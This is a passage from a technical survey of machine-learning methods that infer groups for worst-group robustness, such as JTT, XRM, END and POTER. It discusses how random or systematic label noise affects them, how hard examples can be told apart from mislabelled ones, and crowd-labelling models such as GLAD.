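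The inferred groups also depend on the stage of training at which the method infers them. On Waterbirds, JTT's worst-group accuracy was high when the reference model trained for 40 to 60 epochs (passes through the data), and fell when it trained for much less or much more. Liu and colleagues also recalculated the error set while the second model was training, which gave 77.1% when they did it every 10 epochs and 88.6% when they did it every 50. A related method, CVaR DRO, concentrates on the examples that currently have the highest loss, here a fifth of the data. The share of waterbirds on land in that fifth varied between 1% and 10% during training. The supervisor who labelled a photograph stays the same, so groups that change this much cannot match the supervisors throughout training.

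### Tuning without marked groups

Liu and colleagues tested how much JTT and two related methods depend on group labels in the validation set by repeating the tuning with average accuracy, which doesn't require them.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned with groups | Waterbirds, tuned without | CelebA, tuned with groups | CelebA, tuned without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
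| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |

When tuned without the marked groups, all three methods did worse than ordinary training tuned with them, which reached 72.6% and 47.2%. Tuning for average accuracy tended to select longer training and a weaker penalty on large weights. Both help a model fit its training labels, including those of the conflict items that JTT relies on the reference model to misclassify.

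The validation set can be small. JTT still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with a tenth of the original validation set, or 119 images, but only 76.0% with a twentieth. On CelebA, a twentieth was enough, although that is 993 photographs. Someone must also know the shortcut before marking the images, so a team that doesn't suspect the backgrounds can't build such a set.

If marked examples are available, there may be better uses for them. Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, trained a network normally, then used half of the marked validation examples to retrain its last layer and the other half to choose settings. Without inferring any groups, this method reached worst-group accuracies of 90.9% on Waterbirds, 88.5% on CelebA, 77.4% on MultiNLI and 70.3% on CivilComments, higher than JTT on all four. JTT's success with a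 marked validation set is therefore weak evidence that a partition can be found without knowing the shortcut.

### XRM's answer

Pezeshki and colleagues designed XRM to remove this dependence and used the marked groups only to measure final test accuracy. The table shows worst-group accuracy for Group DRO with three sources of groups.

| Source of groups | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Coloured MNIST |
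|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels only | 67.3% | 68.4% | 68.6% | 66.6% | 9.9% |
| People | 86.5% | 88.3% | 73.4% | 73.8% | 10.1% |
| XRM | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.1% | 72.2% | 69.7% |

On the first four datasets, XRM averaged 80.4%, almost the same as with groups labelled by people. Its large lead on coloured MNIST reflects a limitation of Group DRO more than the quality of the supplied environments. Colour predicts at least 80% of the labels in both environments, while shape predicts only 75%, so a learner that minimizes the worst loss across them still relies on colour. IRM can succeed with the same environments because it is designed to find a relation that stays constant between them.

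In the same paper's comparison of methods without marked groups, JTT reached 71.2% on Waterbirds and 48.3% on CelebA, somewhat better than Liu and colleagues had found. EIIL reached 64.5% and 41.7%. BAM, a more recent method, averaged 79.8% over the four datasets, so XRM was not the only method that did well without marked groups.

XRM's groups also look cleaner than JTT's on Waterbirds. XRM changed labels almost exclusively on birds with mismatched backgrounds, and no landbird on land entered the second environment. But on CivilComments, XRM's groups worked badly with a learner that discards examples until all groups are the same size. Worst-group accuracy was 44.6%, compared with 71.1% using groups marked by people and 65.4% using class labels alone. The same inferred groups gave 72.2% with Group DRO, so how useful a partition is depends partly on the learner used with it.

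Pezeshki and colleagues also applied XRM to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The networks correctly classified images they hadn't trained on of planes in blue skies and deer in green landscapes, and made more mistakes on less typical ones. The background could explain this, but an unusual photograph may also be hard for other reasons, and CIFAR-10 has no marked groups to check against.

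Another test in the XRM paper used DomainBed, a set of benchmarks that combine images from different sources or in different styles. On four of the five datasets, an existing learner, CORAL, did about as well with XRM's environments as with the recorded ones. On the fifth, DomainNet, average accuracy was 35.9% with XRM's environments and 42.0% with the recorded ones. These recorded environments reflect where the data came from more closely than a bird's background does, but the test compared only accuracy, not whether XRM had grouped images from the same source. The recorded environments also separate images by source or style, not by who labelled them.

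### Results from 2024 to 2026

Ghaznavi and colleagues use inferred environments only to choose settings. Their method, EVaLS, retrains a network's last layer on a mix of high-loss and low-loss examples, then selects the version with the best accuracy in its worst inferred environment. Without marked groups, it reached 88.4% on Waterbirds and 85.3% on CelebA, close to the 89.4% and 84.6% it reached when it used marked groups for selection. They excluded MultiNLI and CivilComments because EIIL hardly separates their groups.

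They also found that environments based on the errors of a random last layer on a trained network could still be useful for model selection. Such a layer has learned nothing about who labelled the data or which examples are hard, although the network's features still reflect its training. A partition that helps to choose a model may therefore have no simple interpretation.

Marked groups can be incomplete. In another of their experiments, each image had two shortcuts, but the researchers marked only one. Methods that relied more on the marked groups did worse on the final test, which included both shortcuts, and the gap grew as the unmarked shortcut became stronger. A group based on the unmarked shortcut would look like noise in an audit that used the same marks.

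Newer methods have less need for marked groups, but researchers still use them to compare results. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses a model's uncertainty to detect reliance on a shortcut. NCT, the method in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, does about as well on Waterbirds, coloured MNIST and CelebA as methods that use marked validation groups, but not on UMNIST. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) used worst-group accuracy on marked data to select the final version of every method it compared, including those designed to work without marked groups.

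*The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) tests more directly whether hard examples are the ones that conflict with a shortcut. It trained models on small subsets of each dataset, chosen at random or by a difficulty score that measures how far a model's predictions are from the recorded labels. Using the hardest examples raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 88.6% on a version of coloured MNIST, but lowered it from 44.7% to 31.9% on Waterbirds and from 32.5% to 3.2% on MultiNLI. The hardest coloured digits were evidently useful examples where the shortcut fails. On MultiNLI, average accuracy also fell to 17.5%, below the one in three expected from guessing, so the model seems to have learned something misleading from the hardest pairs.

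*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that inferred groups can also be unreliable for choosing between models. The replication used SpRAy, which groups images by the parts that influenced a model's decision. On the Follicles dataset, selection with the true shortcut labels was fragile but still picked the model that did best on the test set. With SpRAy's labels, validation accuracy had no meaningful relation to test accuracy, and selection was about as good as choosing at random. The study suggests that SpRAy may have found a different shortcut from the one marked in the true labels.

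## Experiments that add wrong labels

In coloured MNIST, flipped labels changed which feature the reference model learned. Other studies flip labels in datasets with a known shortcut to see how the recovered groups change. The researchers know which labels they flipped, so they can check whether a method picks out conflict items, wrong labels or both.

### Random flips and the error set

About 5% of the Waterbirds training images are conflict items. Suppose someone flips 10% of the labels at random, and the reference model has learned only the background. Its error set then contains images with a matching background and a flipped label, which are 9.5% of the data, and conflict items with a correct label, which are 4.5%. About 68% of the error set is mislabelled. If 30% of the labels are flipped, the share rises to 89%.

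Ahn and Yun (2022), in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, compared the scores that JTT, Learning from Failure and a related method, Disen, use to choose examples. All three gave similar scores to correctly labelled conflict items and to mislabelled ordinary examples. As the share of wrong labels grew, all three methods did worse than ordinary training.

Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Group Robustness under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty*, measured how much wrong labels reduce worst-group accuracy on two datasets. They flipped 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels at random and compared existing methods with their own, END (entropy-based debiasing). The table shows the results.

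| Dataset and method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ordinary training | 68.7% | 64.8% | 64.9% | 62.9% |
| Waterbirds, Learning from Failure | 71.0% | 71.0% | 72.6% | 66.0% |
| Waterbirds, JTT | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| Waterbirds, END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| CelebA, ordinary training | 48.7% | 47.7% | 48.0% | 48.5% |
| CelebA, Learning from Failure | 78.8% | 8.0% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
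| CelebA, JTT | 82.2% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 15.1% |
| CelebA, END | 82.6% | 79.7% | 81.1% | 77.8% |

With 10% of the labels flipped, JTT already performed worse than ordinary training on Waterbirds, and Learning from Failure's performance had dropped sharply on CelebA. Learning from Failure's performance stayed about the same on Waterbirds, but it had barely improved on ordinary training there even without the flips.

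JTT's lowest scores are far below guessing, probably because of the repeated examples. Among images with a matching background, the flipped labels enter the error set and the correct ones don't. If a share η of labels is flipped and JTT repeats the error set λ_up times, the wrong labels outweigh the correct ones once

λ_up > (1 − η) / η

The threshold is 9 for 10% flips, 4 for 20% and about 2.3 for 30%. Oh and colleagues added the error set 50 times, so with 30% flips the second model was trained mostly on reversed labels. Its average accuracy on Waterbirds was 10.7%, which suggests that it learned to reverse its answers. With 10% flips the average was 67.0%, higher than this calculation predicts, perhaps because the reference model had memorized some of the flipped labels. Retuning λ_up on reliable validation data could avoid the largest drops in accuracy.

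### High loss and high uncertainty

Oh and colleagues explain the failure with two theorems about a simplified problem. Each example has many binary features, each more common in one class than in the other. They flip a share η of the labels at random and train a linear model on the result.

The theorem about loss considers the share θ of examples with the highest loss. When there are many features, the proportion of these with wrong labels is at least about

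min(1, η/θ)

When 10% of the labels are flipped, almost all of the 5% of examples with the highest loss are mislabelled, as are at least half of the top 20%. With so many informative features, the model nearly always predicts the true label, so when its prediction differs from the recorded label, the recorded label is usually wrong.

The other theorem concerns uncertainty, measured by the entropy of the model's prediction:

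H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Entropy is highest when the model gives both classes a probability of one half, and it doesn't depend on the recorded label. Random flips multiply all the fitted coefficients by the same factor, 1 − 2η. This makes the predictions less confident but doesn't change the order of the examples from most to least uncertain. Since the flips were random, the most uncertain examples are no more likely than others to be mislabelled. By the theorem, they also tend to have few of the features typical of their true class.

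Oh and colleagues treat these as the examples on which a shortcut fails. But their measure counts every feature associated with the class, not only shortcuts, and their appendix describes it roughly as how easy an example is. So the theorem is as much about difficulty as about shortcuts, and a bird in fog could rank as high as a duck on grass. The theorem also assumes that labels are flipped at random. If a worker makes more mistakes on foggy photographs, the uncertain examples will have more wrong labels than average.

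The reference model that had learned a little about birds gave "waterbird" a probability of 0.3 for the duck and 0.03 for the mislabelled sparrow. The sparrow had the higher loss (3.5 compared with 1.2), but the duck had the higher entropy (0.88 bits compared with 0.19), so selecting by entropy would pick the duck. If the model had learned only the background, it would give "waterbird" a probability of 0.1 for both photographs, and their entropies would be equal.

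END is designed to keep its reference model uncertain about photographs like the duck. It uses a loss that limits the influence of implausible labels, adds a penalty for confident predictions, and averages the predictions from several points in training. It then repeats the examples with unusually high entropy and trains a second model in the ordinary way. On Waterbirds with 30% flips, removing either the special loss or the penalty did more harm than removing both. Worst-group accuracy fell from 81.8% to 45.9% without the loss, to 57.0% without the penalty, and to 71.6% without either.

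Even with these measures, conflict items made up at most 30% of the images that END selected in that experiment, compared with 5% of the training data. END avoids concentrating on wrong labels, but it doesn't isolate the conflict items, since most of the images it selected had matching backgrounds.

Ahn and Yun also use entropy, with a reference model trained mainly on low-loss examples. On coloured digits with 1% conflict items and 10% label noise, their method raised accuracy from 39.2% to 91.8% on a test set without the shortcut. When they tried removing suspected wrong labels first, they removed nearly all of the wrong labels but also valuable conflict items.

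### A noise-robust first model

Another possible remedy is to train the reference model with a loss that is robust to wrong labels. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) explain in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* why this doesn't fix the error set. Given a sparrow labelled "waterbird", a robust model still predicts "landbird". The prediction is correct, but it differs from the recorded label, so the sparrow enters the error set.

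RAD is a method similar to JTT that retrains only the last layer of a network. When its first stage used a robust loss, the error set still contained minority examples at every noise level, but it also contained more mislabelled majority examples as the noise increased. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 80.7% with 10% of labels flipped and 46.5% with 20%. Ordinary RAD scored 0% with 20% flipped, so the robust loss helped there. On coloured MNIST with 20% flipped, however, the robust version scored 47.2% and the ordinary version 89.5%.

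SELF, another last-layer method, keeps only the errors with the highest loss, which are most likely to be mislabelled. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 92.8% to 7.6% when 10% of the labels were flipped.

Stromberg and colleagues instead correct the labels before looking for errors. They find each example's nearest neighbours using the features computed by a trained network, then replace the example's label with the majority label among those neighbours. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, about 80% of the neighbours from the same class should still have the correct label, so the majority label is usually correct. The table shows worst-group accuracy with 30% of labels flipped.

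| Dataset | RAD | RAD after the neighbours' vote |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 88.8% | 90.5% |
| CelebA | 0% | 79.5% |
| Waterbirds | 19.5% | 86.9% |
| CivilComments | 54.4% | 78.6% |

Stromberg and colleagues used features from networks trained on clean labels and tuned the methods on a clean validation set. The weights they tried for the error set may also explain part of RAD's collapse. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the smallest was 5. That is below the threshold of 9 for 10% flips, where RAD still reached 79.3% on Waterbirds and 81.8% on CelebA. But it is above the threshold of 4 for 20% flips, where RAD fell to 50.7% and 0%. On the other two datasets they also tried weights of 1 and 3, and RAD held up much better. They attribute the coloured MNIST result to the dataset being easy.

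### Signals other than loss

Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering*, group examples by how each one would change the model. For logistic regression with features x, the gradient is

(p − y) · (x, 1)

The first factor is the error, which can be the same for the duck and the sparrow. The second contains the features, so the gradients differ if the features describe the bird. Zeng and colleagues expect conflict items of one kind to form a cluster, and mislabelled examples to lie apart from the clusters and from each other. They measured how well the clusters matched the known groups using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one. On Waterbirds, the best clustering by gradient scored 0.75 both with and without added outliers, compared with 0.39 for the best clustering by features alone.

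Jo and colleagues abandon loss because mislabelled examples often have high losses and because, even with correct labels, an example's loss depends on the model and how long it was trained. Their method, POTER, compares the training images with a reference set of correctly labelled images by optimal transport, which finds the way to rearrange one collection of points to match another with the least total movement. POTER measures movement by the squared distance between image features and only matches images with the same recorded label.

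The calculation gives each training example a number fᵢ, which shows how much the cost would rise if that example had more weight. POTER then sets

wᵢ ∝ exp(−fᵢ / τ)

where τ controls how uneven the weights are. Images that resemble the reference set, such as the duck on grass, therefore get high weights. The features come from a network trained on general photographs, which means that POTER needs no reference model trained on the noisy labels.

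This reference set gives POTER a lot of information. For Waterbirds, it normally has 599 conflict items with correct labels, about two and a half times the 240 in the training data. In tests with clean training labels, POTER reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.9% with the full set and 89.8% with a tenth of it. When Jo and colleagues flipped 30% of the reference labels, POTER's accuracy was 82.5%. Using the whole validation set without group labels gave 89.3%, but in that set each type of bird already appears equally often on land and water.

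With 30% random flips in the training data, POTER reached 85.3% on Waterbirds and 78.2% on CelebA. Group DRO fell from 90.6% to 52.2% on Waterbirds even though it was given every training image's group, so correct groups do not protect a learner from wrong labels. The nearest-neighbour method reached 68.9%, compared with the 86.9% that Stromberg and colleagues had reported. Jo and colleagues explain that the method's gains shrink when the noise affects the whole training process.

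### Errors concentrated in minority groups

Jo and colleagues then flipped labels only in the minority groups, which were the two kinds of conflict item in Waterbirds and blond men in CelebA. The table shows worst-group accuracy by the share of labels flipped in those groups.

| Dataset and method | 10% | 30% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, nearest neighbours | 88.1% | 72.6% | 17.9% | 7.5% |
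| Waterbirds, POTER | 90.0% | 86.4% | 82.4% | 78.3% |
| CelebA, nearest neighbours | 79.4% | 73.3% | 73.0% | 63.7% |
| CelebA, POTER | 90.6% | 87.6% | 87.2% | 84.8% |

In Waterbirds, 60% of the conflict items is 144 images, or 3% of the training data. Flipping 10% of all labels changes about 480, yet the nearest-neighbour method still reached 82.4%. Which images have wrong labels can therefore matter more than how many do. When most ducks on grass are mislabelled, a vote among similar photographs returns the same wrong label. POTER can still recognize the mislabelled ducks because its reference set has correct labels.

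Jo and colleagues compared only these two methods in this setting. JTT might behave quite differently here than with random flips. As in the worked example, its error set would contain only correctly labelled examples if the reference model had learned the background, and only wrongly labelled ones if the model had learned to recognize birds.

### Which supervisors these errors resemble

Random flips resemble the errors of a careless supervisor who is equally likely to mislabel any photograph, and flips concentrated in one group resemble those of a supervisor who struggles with a particular kind of item. Neither experiment was designed to imitate a supervisor who consistently follows a wrong rule, but the Waterbirds version of concentrated noise can do so.

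In the worked example, supervisor B labelled by background and mislabelled 30% of the conflict items. Flipping 30% of the labels in both conflict groups produces the same label frequencies. The Waterbirds results at 30% therefore also apply to a file with supervisors like A and B only if the team assigned the photographs at random and B's rule used the marked shortcut.

The CelebA version doesn't have this property. Jo and colleagues flipped labels only for blond men. A supervisor who labelled by gender would call blond men "not blond" and would also call non-blond women "blond". If that supervisor labelled a random 30% of the training photographs, about 416 blond men and 21,500 non-blond women would have wrong labels.

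| Source of wrong labels | In the error set if the reference model knows only the background | In the error set if it recognizes the birds |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | Those on photographs with a matching background | All |
| Slips on conflict items only | None | All |
| A rule that follows the background | None | All |
| A rule that calls every gull a landbird | Gulls on water | All gulls, unless the model has learned the rule |

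A consistent rule can also break methods that rely on wrong labels being scattered. Landbirds on water that B labelled "waterbird" have similar features and similar errors, so clustering by gradient would probably put them together. The method might then treat B's mistakes as a minority group and give them more weight.

No published experiment seems to run EIIL or JTT on labels from several rule-following supervisors and check whether the recovered groups match the supervisors. In the closest work, Dawson and Polikar simulated supervisors with neural networks, each trained on its own small set of examples. Ten networks labelled handwritten digits, with natural error rates of about 7.6%, and five labelled photographs of house numbers, with rates of about 9%. Hostile supervisors gave their second-best guess instead of their best, which with two classes would always be the opposite label. Three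 leading methods for learning from wrong labels failed under these attacks. But the data had no planted shortcut, and the experiment didn't include JTT or EIIL.

Oh and colleagues tested a dataset of how strongly drugs bind to proteins, in which any value below 5 is recorded as 5. Measurements also vary with laboratory conditions. Repeating the 500 examples with the highest loss raised the worst-group squared error from 0.860 to 1.196, while END lowered it to 0.785. The result can't be attributed to the recording rule without a count of how many of the 500 had altered values.

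Weak-to-strong training provides labels from a single supervisor whose errors are systematic. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) trained a weak teacher on data with a small minority group and had it label new examples for a stronger student. In their theory, the student improves on the teacher if it receives enough labels and the minority group's share is the same in the teacher's training data and the new examples. The improvement shrinks as the two shares diverge, and can disappear. Their remedy is to retrain the student on the examples it is most confident about, whereas JTT gives extra weight to the examples its first model gets wrong.

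## Telling hard examples from wrongly labelled ones

JTT gives extra weight to the examples its reference model gets wrong, while methods designed for noisy labels usually remove such examples or correct their labels. Which works better depends on how many of those examples are hard and how many have wrong labels. Researchers have tried to tell hard examples from wrongly labelled ones by following a model's predictions through training, or by collecting several labels for each example.

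### Measures of difficulty

*Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) surveys methods for finding wrong labels. Most of these methods train a model and score each example by how badly its label fits what the model has learned. Researchers also use many of these scores to measure how difficult an example is.

| Measure | Calculation |
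|---|---|
| Loss | Minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the recorded label |
| Confidence | That probability, often averaged over training |
| Variability | How much the probability changes during training, or how often the model switches to the recorded label from another |
| Margin | The score for the recorded label minus the highest score for any other label |
| Held-out error | The loss or error rate of models that did not train on the example |

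All of these difficulty measures depend on the recorded label, so an easy photograph with a wrong label also counts as difficult. Suppose a gull in fog is correctly labelled "waterbird" and a sparrow is mislabelled "waterbird". If a model gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.3 for each photograph, the loss is 1.2 for both.

Averaging over many similar photographs doesn't solve the problem. If there are two classes, the model gives the true class a probability q, and a share η of the labels are wrong, the average loss is

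(1 − η)(−log q) + η(−log(1 − q))

The average loss is about 0.7 for foggy photographs with perfect labels, where the model can only guess and q is 0.5. It is also about 0.7 for clear photographs with q = 0.95 if 22% of their labels are wrong.

An unusual label is easier to judge when the dataset has many similar examples. If hundreds of similar photographs have the label "landbird", a single "waterbird" among them looks suspicious. George and colleagues point out that with only a few similar photographs, the exception could be a mistake or a rare example that the model needs to learn from. They also found it hard to define a wrong label when the input doesn't determine the class. They call a label wrong if its true probability, given the input, is below a chosen threshold. If only 1% of the birds that look a certain way are waterbirds, a correct "waterbird" label on one of them could count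 as an error.

### Agreement between label and prediction

In *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) changed some of the labels in medical image datasets and recorded the entropy of a network's predictions throughout training. Entropy fell steadily for correctly labelled images and stayed high for mislabelled ones. But it also stayed high for some hard images with correct labels. One such image, of a mole, had almost the same entropy curve as a mislabelled image of a mole.

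In the theorem by Oh and colleagues, by contrast, random flips didn't make the most uncertain examples any more likely to be mislabelled. That theorem concerns a linear model, but a deep network can partly fit a single wrong label, which probably makes it less certain about that image.

To separate hard images from mislabelled ones, Li and colleagues add a sign to the entropy. Their signed entropy integral (SEI) is

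SEI(x, y) = Σₜ sₜ H(pₜ(x))

Here pₜ is the network's prediction after epoch t and H is its entropy. The sign sₜ is +1 if the most likely class matches the recorded label and −1 if it doesn't. With invented probabilities for the gull and the sparrow at four points in training, the calculation looks like this:

| Photograph | Probability of "waterbird" | Total entropy | Total signed entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
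| Gull in fog, correctly labelled "waterbird" | 0.40, 0.45, 0.60, 0.70 | 3.8 bits | −0.1 bits |
| Sparrow, wrongly labelled "waterbird" | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 | 3.7 bits | −3.7 bits |

The network eventually learns the gull, so the positive and negative terms nearly cancel. It disagrees with the sparrow's label throughout.

Li and colleagues tested SEI on images of skin lesions, retinas and prostate tissue. They changed between 10% and 50% of the labels, favouring classes that a trained network tends to confuse with the true one. The next table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for finding the changed labels. The last row gives the score for flagging every image.

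| Score used | Skin, 10% wrong | Skin, 50% | Retina, 10% | Retina, 50% | Prostate, 10% | Prostate, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, whole of training | 35.3 | 63.7 | 42.9 | 61.1 | 51.8 | 65.9 |
| Signed entropy, last epoch only | 35.7 | 63.2 | 39.2 | 61.3 | 41.7 | 56.9 |
| Margin, whole of training | 43.0 | 71.4 | 41.4 | 61.8 | 61.3 | 76.5 |
| Signed entropy, whole of training (SEI) | 47.8 | 79.9 | 46.6 | 73.0 | 73.2 | 81.9 |
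| Flag every image | 18.2 | 66.7 | 18.2 | 66.7 | 18.2 | 66.7 |

When half the labels were wrong, entropy alone did slightly worse than flagging everything. SEI did much better, and it needed both the sign and the full course of training. Even so, if precision and recall were equal, its F1 of 47.8 would mean that more than half of the skin images it flagged had correct labels. On prostate tissue with half the labels wrong, SEI flagged between 14% and 26% of the correctly labelled images, depending on the class.

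SEI also did best on two datasets with real labelling errors. On chest X-rays, its F1 was 83.6, compared with 80.3 for the margin method. The recorded labels for the X-rays came from written reports, and the reference answers came from a majority of five radiologists. On CIFAR-100N, a set of everyday photographs labelled by people, SEI scored 81.4 and the next best method scored 79.2.

None of these tests included a planted shortcut. If a network relied on the background throughout training, its predictions would differ from the label of the duck on grass as persistently as from the sparrow's label, and SEI would flag both.

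### Errors that follow a rule

George and colleagues compared ten detection methods on 19 datasets of text and tables, training about three million models. In one set of tests, they gave 30% of the examples a random label. In another, the labels came from imperfect automatic rules, which are supervisors with systematic errors.

Removing suspicious examples usually worked less well on rule-based errors than on random ones, and a method's results on random errors did little to predict its results on rule-based ones. Tests with randomly flipped labels may therefore be a poor guide to a file labelled partly by a supervisor like B, who followed the background. No method was clearly the best, but AGRA was the most consistent. It checks whether an example would push the model in a different direction from most other examples.

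The methods also needed some reliable labels. The final model usually improved when George and colleagues used correctly labelled validation data to decide how many examples to remove. It did not improve when the validation labels contained the same kind of errors as the training labels, and removing nothing often appeared to be the best choice. If the same rule labelled both datasets, its mistakes in the training data look correct when judged against the validation data.

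Most methods removed a larger share of the rarer classes, probably because they are harder to learn. Li and colleagues found no such bias on prostate tissue, where SEI flagged correct labels least often in the smallest class. But that class made up about 17% of the images, whereas waterbirds on land are 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set.

### Hard examples with correct labels

Hard examples can harm a model even if their labels are correct. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) studied pairs of chatbot answers in which a supervisor had marked one as better. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model to make the preferred answers more likely relative to the rejected ones.

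To measure difficulty, they trained models on half of the pairs and calculated the loss on the other half, using three random splits. The ranking of pairs by loss closely matched the order in which models learned to tell the better answer from the worse one, and that order was similar across repeated runs. All four models, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters, did better when trained only on the easiest 50% or 60% of the pairs. On the larger dataset, including the difficult pairs lowered the models' win rate against GPT-4 Turbo by 9.4%.

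If most of the difficult pairs had the wrong answer marked as better, reversing their labels should have helped. Gao and colleagues reversed the hardest 40% of pairs in a small, high-quality dataset and trained one model on the result, but performance still dropped. It is therefore unlikely that most of those labels were wrong. A large minority could still have been wrong, because if 30% were, reversing every label in the group would make 70% wrong.

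A more selective test on the larger dataset, which is known to contain wrong labels, gave a similar result. It reversed only the pairs that a separate reward model flagged as mislabelled. For one model, this raised the length-adjusted win rate from 15.1% to 15.4%, while training on the easier half raised it to 27.1%. Some of the remaining pairs may have had two good answers, so supervisors would have disagreed about which was better.

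Gao and colleagues argue that the difficult pairs are too hard for the model to learn. In their experiments, the share of the data that was best to train on rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model. This increase would be surprising if the difficulty came mainly from wrong labels, although a larger model may also be better at ranking the wrong labels last.

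Removing hard examples can also lower a model's performance. One model scored 30.4% on a mathematics test after ordinary DPO, but 14.5% after training on only the easier half of the data. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop partly to answers in the wrong format and partly to the removal of mathematical examples, which were often among the hardest. Training on 60% of the data instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%.

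### Estimating difficulty and ability together

With several labels per item, difficulty can be measured by how often supervisors get an item wrong, without training a model on its content. In 2009, Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, introduced GLAD, which estimates the true labels, the difficulty of each image and the ability of each supervisor together. The probability that supervisor j labels image i correctly is

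1 / (1 + exp(−aⱼ bᵢ))

where aⱼ is the supervisor's ability and bᵢ is the easiness of the image. A supervisor with zero ability guesses, and one with negative ability tends to give the opposite of the true label. The method alternates between estimating the true labels from the current abilities and difficulties, and updating the abilities and difficulties from those labels.

The formula depends only on the product of ability and easiness. A supervisor with ability 0.5 on an image with easiness 1 is correct 62% of the time, and so is a supervisor with ability 2 on an image with easiness 0.25. Telling these cases apart requires other labels from the same supervisor and other labels on the same image.

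The table below shows why both are needed. Four supervisors, P, Q, R and S, look at four photographs of waterbirds. The file keeps one label per photograph: P's for the first, Q's for the second, R's for the third and S's for the fourth. W stands for "waterbird" and L for "landbird".

| Photograph | Label in the file | Answers from P, Q, R, S if photograph 3 is hard | Answers from P, Q, R, S if R is a poor supervisor |
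|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W | W, W, W, W | W, W, L, W |
| 2 | W | W, W, W, W | W, W, W, W |
| 3 | L | W, L, L, W | W, W, L, W |
| 4 | W | W, W, W, W | W, W, L, W |

The file is the same whether photograph 3 is hard or supervisor R is poor. The two cases are easy to distinguish with all the answers and the names, because the disagreement is all about photograph 3 in the first case and all comes from R in the second. With all the answers but no names, a poor R would produce three photographs with one dissenting answer each, but so would three different supervisors who each made one mistake. Names without repeated labels would not be enough either, since R might have received the hard photographs.

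Whitehill and colleagues tested GLAD against simpler methods in a simulation with 50 supervisors and 1,000 images, half of them hard. GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, compared with 8.4% for the Dawid-Skene model, which ignores item difficulty, and 11.2% for majority vote. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad supervisors as 25 to 1, but majority vote would then make almost no mistakes, so the ratio was probably 1 to 25. In a test with real workers, 20 people online judged whether smiles in 160 photographs showed enjoyment. GLAD agreed with experts on 78.1% of the photographs and majority vote on 71.9%.

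GLAD is related to item response theory, which researchers developed to analyse tests. The simplest form of that theory, the Rasch model, sets the log-odds of a correct answer equal to the person's ability minus the item's difficulty. Under GLAD, a very hard image reduces any supervisor with positive ability to guessing. Under the Rasch model, such an image can make most supervisors wrong more often than right, as might happen with a misleading photograph such as the duck on grass.

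Unlike test designers, people who collect labels usually don't know the correct answers. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, examined how much this matters by fitting each model with and without the true labels on six datasets, which had named annotators and an average of 3 to 51 labels per item. Estimates of annotator ability agreed closely on every dataset except CIFAR10N, which has only three labels per image. Estimates of item difficulty agreed less well. One likely reason is that most annotators labelled many items, while most items had only a few labels.

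The models also improved the inferred labels, but usually only slightly. On photographs of similar-looking animals, F1 was 81.2 for majority vote, 84.3 for Dawid-Skene and 84.6 for the best item response model.

Like Dawid-Skene, the simpler item response models fit equally well with the classes swapped, so Wullschleger and colleagues start from the majority vote. They warn that an annotator with a valid minority view may receive a low ability score. In the bird file, that could happen to the ornithologist, whose rule for gulls differs from the others'.

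### Why hard items and wrong labels occur together

Weak supervisors make most of their mistakes on hard items. In Whitehill and colleagues' simulation, good and bad supervisors both labelled every easy image correctly. On hard images, the good ones were correct 95% of the time and the bad ones 54%. Flagging every label on a hard image would therefore catch all the wrong ones, but most of the flagged labels would be correct, even among those from bad supervisors.

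The tests with changed medical labels didn't reproduce this pattern. Li and colleagues chose at random which images in each class to mislabel, so hard images were no more likely than easy ones to have wrong labels. The X-rays and CIFAR-100N are more realistic in this respect, but the scores don't show how many of the false alarms were hard images.

Items that are hard for the supervisor may also be hard for the model, and then a wrong label causes no disagreement between them. In the worked example with supervisors A and B, if the network relied on the background throughout training, SEI would accept B's wrong labels on conflict items and flag A's correct ones.

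Scores like these are most useful for deciding which labels to check. George and colleagues replaced the 10% of labels that each method rated least reliable with the correct ones. On most datasets, this improved the final model more than correcting a random 10%. But like EIIL and JTT, these methods don't use the supervisor's identity. Someone who checks the photograph can confirm that the label is wrong, but won't know who or what supplied it.

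## Checks on data where the supervisor is known

Some datasets record who supplied each label. A researcher can hide those names, run EIIL or JTT on the remaining data, and measure how well the resulting groups match the supervisors.

### Hiding the supervisors, then looking for them

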